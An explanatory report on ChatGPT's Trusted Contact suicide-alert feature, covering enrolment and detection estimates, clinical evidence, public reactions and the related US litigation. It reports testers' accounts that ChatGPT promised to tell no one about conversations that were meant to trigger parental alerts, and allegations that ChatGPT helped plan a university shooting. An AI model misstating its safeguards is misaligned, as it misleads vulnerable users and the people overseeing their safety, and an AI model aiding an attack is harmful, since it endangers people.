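Enrolment may well be low. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT asked her to pick a voice but didn't mention the feature.

Trusted Contact's reach depends on enrolment among people at risk, which could differ from the rate among all users. Raila said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. This could raise enrolment among those who most need it, but the suggestion would often come late, because no alert can go out until the contact accepts, and they have a week to do that.

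#### Is 70% a reasonable guess for detection?

It may be much too high. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts and received none. The institute's Robbie Torney says in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that ChatGPT told testers it wouldn't tell anyone about the conversation.

OpenAI objected that many of the accounts hadn't finished linking, which takes time because the process includes checking parents' identities. But even if only four accounts had finished, a system that catches 70% of cases would miss all four less than 1% of the time, assuming the accounts were independent tests. The result is therefore unlikely for a system that catches 70% of cases, unless nearly all of the accounts were still linking or the reviewers saw the conversations and decided that they weren't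 real emergencies.

The institute's two alerts came from an account with 251 crisis prompts. They are harder to turn into a detection rate, because a working system wouldn't send a separate alert for every prompt from the same teenager.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested a related system and suspects that its alerts depend on an account's history. If Trusted Contact works the same way, it would be better at finding people like Adam and Zane, who confided in ChatGPT for months, than someone who mentions suicide for the first time. This is a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI has published a similar test of Trusted Contact.

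With a detection rate of 10%, the example gives 1,920 alerts, or 0.16% of the people at risk. Enrolment would still limit the feature's reach the most, but improving detection would be nearly as urgent.

All of these totals are for alerts sent, including any that contacts don't read in time to help. If only half of the contacts read theirs in time, the original 13,440 would fall to 6,720.

### What does clinical research suggest?

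Trusted Contact is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on suicide. Its design borrows from several older ideas, which researchers have studied in quite different settings.

In its launch post, OpenAI calls social connection one of the most important protective factors against suicide. There is good evidence of a strong association between the two. *Association Between Social Integration and Suicide Among Women in the United States* (Tsai, Lucas and Kawachi, 2015) followed 72,607 nurses for up to 18 years. The most socially connected women had a 77% lower risk of suicide than the most isolated, after adjustment for other differences. Only 43 of the women died by suicide, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Depression can also cause people to withdraw from others, which would produce some of the same pattern.

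The study measured marriage, friendships, and membership of religious and other groups, which people build up over decades. Texting a friend depends on such a relationship already existing, so the feature doesn't help people with no one to name, who are probably among those at highest risk.

**Safety planning.** A safety plan is a short written list that a patient makes with a clinician. It covers warning signs, ways of coping, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professionals to call, and ways to make the home safer. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covered 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Five departments offered a plan plus at least two phone calls after discharge. Over six months, 3.0% of their patients attempted suicide or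 showed other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the other four.

That is a large difference, though the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Naming a friend was only one part of the plan, and the patient decided when to call. Trusted Contact also has users name someone, but without a clinician's help. Jennifer Lockman, the psychologist at the University of Alabama, told NPR that a chatbot can't replicate the way a trained professional helps a patient work out who their contacts should be.

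The closest match to Trusted Contact is probably the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital. Each teenager named several caring adults, whom a parent had to approve. Staff taught those adults about the teenager's condition and phoned them every week for three months. King and colleagues randomly assigned 448 suicidal teenagers to the programme plus usual care or to usual care alone. In 2009 they reported no effect on suicide attempts and only limited benefits overall. But when they checked death records 11 to 14 years after the teenagers entered the trial, they found two deaths from any cause in the programme group and 13 in the other (King and colleagues, 2019).

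This result is hard to interpret. The difference in deaths is striking, but there were few deaths, many weren't recorded as suicides, and it's odd that a programme with so little effect in its first year would save lives a decade later. The programme also gave the adults far more help than OpenAI gives trusted contacts, who get an explanation of the role and a link to advice. Still, this is some of the best evidence for letting people choose their own supporters, and it comes from teenagers, who can't use Trusted Contact. The programme's use of parental approval resembles a version for teenagers that OpenAI raised in August 2025 but hasn't released.

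**Follow-up after a crisis.** *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) studied 843 people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and refused further treatment. Staff sent half of them short, friendly letters at least four times a year for five years. That group had a significantly lower suicide rate for the first two years, after which the difference shrank. But when Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled 12 later trials of letters, calls and postcards, they found no significant reduction in suicides or in the number of people who harmed themselves again, though there were fewer repeat episodes per person.

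People the patients had met in hospital sent those letters for years and asked for nothing. Trusted Contact sends one notice to a third person, and any follow-up depends on that person. OpenAI does advise contacts to agree on a time to check in again, which is the part of its guidance that best fits this research.

Schools offer the nearest real-world experience with automated alerts. Many American districts use software that scans students' work and messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other trouble, then alerts staff. Ayer and colleagues (2023), at the research organisation RAND, found that some school staff credited these tools with identifying students whom nobody had noticed, but that there was very little research on how accurate the tools are or whether they do harm.

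Over ten months, the monitoring company Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents, according to records the Associated Press obtained in 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Gaggle has people review what its software flags, so human review doesn't remove every false alarm.

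These figures cover many kinds of incident, not just suicide, and the students hadn't chosen the monitoring. OpenAI sets its own threshold and could make it much stricter. But unlike a school counsellor, who can open the student's essay, a trusted contact can't see what triggered a false alarm. If two in three alerts were wrong, 8,960 of the 13,440 in the example would scare someone unnecessarily.

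### How did people react to the launch?

Clinicians were mostly positive but doubted the feature would reach the people who need it most. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, tested the setup process for NPR. She found the steps simple and the wording easy to follow, but said she might have struggled if she had been very upset. Lockman called the feature "another opportunity to provide human support and connection", despite her doubts about leaving a chatbot to help people choose a contact.

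Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins has a more basic concern about any alert that goes to a friend. She told NPR that someone who intends to die needs "a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment" and can get them into care. OpenAI says it doesn't expect contacts to do that job. It tells them that they aren't counsellors or crisis responders, and it continues to show users hotlines. That partly answers her concern, but the friend is still the only person outside the company who is told about the danger, so much depends on whether they call a professional.

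The warmest praise came from people with ties to OpenAI. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech computing professor who sits on the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, called the feature "a step forward to human empowerment" on OpenAI's launch page. The American Psychological Association worked on the feature with OpenAI, and its chief executive also endorsed it. The association's Vaile Wright was less positive about chatbots in general, telling NPR that companies' guardrails "start to fail". NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee said on Connecticut Public (2026) that other experts thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer over the past year.

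Some critics worry about surveillance. The day after the launch, Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, suggested that the people most at risk might find ways to avoid setting off the system. Privacy advocates have raised a related objection to school monitoring. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that this monitoring had made police involvement in students' lives routine, even at home.

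OpenAI's design answers much of Laird's objection. Adults choose whether to enrol, the alert goes to a friend, not the police, and it includes nothing the user wrote. Allison's point is harder to answer. ChatGPT warns users before a conversation goes to human review, so anyone who wants to avoid an alert learns what kind of remark to leave out next time. Removing the warning would make evasion harder, but OpenAI's staff would then read people's most private conversations without telling them.

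Laura Reiley has been one of the most persistent critics among bereaved families. Her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "a heartbreaking situation" and told NPR that it was still working with mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds in difficult moments. Its spokesperson also pointed to Trusted Contact when NPR ran the story in August 2026.

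Reiley returned to the subject that October in a Vanity Fair essay. Altman had said that OpenAI relies on experts, and that the experts aren't sure how a chatbot should handle these crises. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley rejected that answer. She asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians, but did not address her request.

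Her proposal would need families' consent, and some users would not have wanted anyone to read their chats. But it could replace several of the guesses in the example above with data. Researchers could measure how many of these users had ever told ChatGPT they were suicidal, and how long before they died. They could also run OpenAI's detection software on the old conversations to see how many it would have flagged while there was still time for a friend to act.

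## Does launching the feature help or hurt OpenAI in court?

Trusted Contact came too late for the people in the first lawsuits, but their families' lawyers may want a jury to hear about it. They might argue that if OpenAI could alert a friend in May 2026, it could have done so in July 2025, when Zane Shamblin died. California's evidence rules restrict that argument for some claims and allow it for others. The launch may also have given OpenAI new legal duties to people who have since enrolled, because a company that offers protection can be liable for providing it carelessly.

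### What a jury may hear about the later alerts

If, after an accident, someone takes a precaution that would have made it less likely, Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code makes evidence of that precaution "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event" (FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*). *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* (Seber and Bulger, 2022) explains the reason with the example of a broken staircase. A landlord who expects a jury to treat a repair as an admission of fault may leave the stairs broken, and someone else may fall.

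The rule covers more than physical repairs. In *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (2014), a jeweller sued a shopping centre's owner for negligence after an armed robbery. The owner later hired a guard to patrol the common areas, but the trial judge kept this from the jury, and the California Court of Appeal agreed. Launching Trusted Contact is more like hiring a guard than making a repair, since it also adds people who look out for danger. So the Shamblins probably can't use the launch to prove that OpenAI was careless in 2025.

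Strict product liability works differently because of the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle that plunged 500 feet into a canyon. He argued that its aluminium gearbox had broken from metal fatigue. Three years after the accident the manufacturer switched to iron, and Ault's lawyers told the jury so. The court upheld his $700,000 verdict for two main reasons:

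- Section 1151 bars later precautions only as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, and a plaintiff in a strict liability case doesn't have to prove either.
- A mass producer has good reasons to fix a defect anyway, because leaving it in place would bring more lawsuits and bad publicity. The court thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that such a company would hold back an improvement just to keep it out of evidence.

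Justice Clark dissented. He pointed out that companies change their products for many reasons, such as cost and sales, and that jurors who hear about only one change may take it as an admission. His objection applies well to ChatGPT, which OpenAI revises constantly.

Ten years later, in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court of California applied the same reasoning to warnings. After a roofer slipped on an oily panel and fell 25 feet, the manufacturer added a warning to its dealer literature. The families could use this ruling in their strict liability claims for failure to warn, if OpenAI has added relevant warnings since the deaths.

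The roofer's jury considered negligence and strict liability in the same trial, as a jury in the Raines' case might. A judge can tell jurors to use the later change for one claim and ignore it for the other, but that instruction is hard to follow.

The families can use *Ault* only if ChatGPT counts as a product, which is still disputed in the coordinated proceeding. If Judge Schulman decides that it is a service, the strict liability claims fail and section 1151 governs the remaining negligence claims. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the main case he cites is a 1984 tax dispute, which is weak support for a rule about injuries.

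#### Was a safer design feasible?

Plaintiffs can also use a later precaution in a negligence case for purposes other than proving fault, such as showing that the precaution was feasible. Seber and Bulger cite a case in which a company put up a protective barricade after an accident, and the plaintiff could show that putting it up had taken less than an hour.

This argument works best if OpenAI claims that it couldn't have built an alert system in 2025. OpenAI could avoid it by conceding that alerts were possible but arguing that they would have invaded users' privacy. OpenAI would also have to be careful with its witnesses. If the person who ordered Trusted Contact testified that ChatGPT's earlier safeguards were adequate, the families' lawyers could ask why that person added another.

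Feasibility matters in the strict liability claims too. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what drawbacks it would have had.

Trusted Contact is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could have built alerts for adults earlier. It relies on classifiers and human reviewers, both of which OpenAI was already using by August 2025, though not to alert relatives. It is much weaker evidence for the compulsory alerts that the Shamblins want, because it works only for people who have named a contact. It also has little bearing on Adam Raine's case, because he was too young to use it. His parents would do better to cite the parental alerts that OpenAI introduced less than six months after he died.

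Even when section 1151 allows the evidence, a judge can exclude it if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI would have a reasonable argument for excluding it in Zane's case, since nobody knows whether he would have enrolled.

#### Other courts and other uses

Federal courts are stricter than California's. Since 1997, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 has also barred later precautions as proof of a product defect, according to the legal textbook section *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*. Emily Lyons, who is suing in federal court in San Francisco over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death, would therefore face a restriction that doesn't apply to strict liability claims in the city's state court. She could still use Trusted Contact to show that such a precaution was feasible if OpenAI disputed it. Some states have also rejected California's approach. Minnesota's courts,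 for example, don't admit later changes to prove a design defect, according to a committee comment published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes.

These rules limit what a jury hears but not what lawyers can obtain in discovery, so the families can ask for OpenAI's internal documents about Trusted Contact even if a judge later excludes evidence of the feature from the trial.

The launch could help OpenAI resist the order the Shamblins want, because the company can now reply that any adult with a personal account can name a contact. A judge who finds this opt-in system adequate may see no need to order a compulsory one.

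### Does offering alerts create a duty to provide them carefully?

A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning usually has no legal duty to help. But someone who starts a rescue has to carry it out with reasonable care. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that California courts follow on this point, extends the principle to anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable for physical harm in either of two situations:

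- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The harm happened because the other person relied on them.

A neighbouring rule, section 324A, can also cover reliance by a third person.

In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), a woman injured on a highway said that the police officers who came to help had failed to collect evidence she needed to sue those responsible. The California Supreme Court held that stopping to help didn't by itself create a duty to collect evidence. The officers hadn't made her position worse or led her to rely on them to investigate. OpenAI could similarly argue that scanning a conversation for danger doesn't amount to a promise to protect the user.

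That argument is weaker for someone who enrolled in Trusted Contact, because OpenAI invited them to set up a specific protection. No court appears to have decided whether the feature creates a duty, so the following case is hypothetical.

In a hypothetical case, Nora, 34, names her brother as her Trusted Contact, and he accepts. He stops phoning her every night because he expects ChatGPT to alert him if she is in danger. At 9 pm one evening she tells ChatGPT that she plans to kill herself, and she dies at 11 pm. Any claim against OpenAI would depend on what went wrong.

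**The software misses her message.** Every classifier misses some cases, so one failure doesn't prove negligence. Nora's family would need evidence of carelessness, for example that OpenAI knew the software often failed in long conversations and hadn't tried to fix it. They could argue that the feature left Nora worse off, because without it her brother would have called.

If the software flags the message but a reviewer decides that Nora is writing fiction, the family has to show that a reasonably careful reviewer would have decided differently, because a wrong decision isn't necessarily negligent.

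**The alert arrives late.** Suppose ChatGPT tells Nora at 9:05 pm that it may notify her brother, and she waits for him instead of calling a crisis line. The review takes three hours, although OpenAI aims to finish in under one, and her brother gets the alert after midnight. This is probably the family's best case, because Nora relied directly on the warning. They would still have to prove that carelessness, such as having too few reviewers on duty, caused the delay, and that her brother could have reached her if the alert had arrived by about 10 pm.

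Suppose instead that her brother had kept calling and Nora had ignored the warning. The family would have a much harder case, even if OpenAI had been careless. The late alert would have left Nora no worse off than if OpenAI had never offered the feature, and the rule doesn't usually make someone liable just for failing to improve another person's chances.

OpenAI reduces its legal risk by describing Trusted Contact cautiously. It says that ChatGPT "may" notify the contact, that the feature is not an emergency service and that users shouldn't rely on it alone. These statements make it harder to prove that someone reasonably relied on the feature, but a jury might give them less weight if ChatGPT had told a user in crisis that help was coming.

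That is close to what Joshua Enneking's family alleges. Their difficulty is that OpenAI offered no police referral for self-harm, so the promise, if there was one, came only from ChatGPT. A Canadian tribunal considered a similar problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a fare discount. The tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision doesn't bind a California court, and a refund claim is very different from a wrongful-death claim, but OpenAI would probably have trouble arguing that ChatGPT's statements aren't its own.

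#### Did legal risk affect the design?

Making the feature opt-in limits how many people can say they relied on it. If alerts were mandatory, OpenAI could face such claims over far more users. A cautious lawyer could well have recommended the opt-in design and its warnings.

That is only an inference, because no published document shows that liability influenced the choice, and OpenAI has explained its treatment of adults in terms of privacy and freedom. Discovery may not settle the question, because attorney-client privilege usually protects confidential legal advice.

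### Does a chatbot company have to warn other people?

The best-known American case on warning others is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which could mean warning the victim or telling the police. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

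A therapist's duty to warn comes from the special relationship between therapist and patient. Plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT has a similar relationship with people who confide in it for months. But ChatGPT isn't a licensed professional, and the same duty could push OpenAI into reporting large numbers of people who were only joking or venting.

*Tarasoff* is even harder to apply to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a patient who might harm herself, but it left open a claim that he had treated her carelessly. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal 24-year-old had no duty to refer him to a professional. Both cases are closer to the Trusted Contact debate than *Tarasoff* is, and OpenAI can cite them against any claim that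 it had to tell a user's family.

#### The Florida State University case

Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing in "this terrible crime", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the suit has eight counts, including one for negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment means supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier should know is likely to misuse it.

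OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360 reported that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Joshi's reply on free speech doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed a duty, but her allegation that ChatGPT helped plan the attack suggests an answer. The rule that nobody has to protect a stranger is for bystanders. Florida's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that people whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others generally owe them reasonable care. If the judge sees OpenAI as having helped create the danger, Joshi may not need to show a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*. She would still have to prove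 that the company should have foreseen the harm and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it.

#### The same defence in the Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI has made a similar argument against the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

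It is harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance about the school shooter. The company had flagged and banned her account in June 2025, and its staff had debated whether to tell the police. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell them (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they also suggest its systems had many chances to notice her.

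#### What judges have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's duty-to-warn defence in either case. In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let claims including wrongful death proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

A California judge has ordered OpenAI to act for the safety of someone other than the user. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn temporarily required the company to keep a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She had already told the court who she was and what danger she faced, so the judge didn't have to decide whether OpenAI should have discovered the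 risk or warned her.

Trusted Contact could make OpenAI's position in the violence cases slightly more awkward. The company now has people who review dangerous conversations and aim to decide within an hour whether to notify someone outside the chat. Plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that warnings are practical. They would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to warn, particularly when the user had never agreed to a warning.
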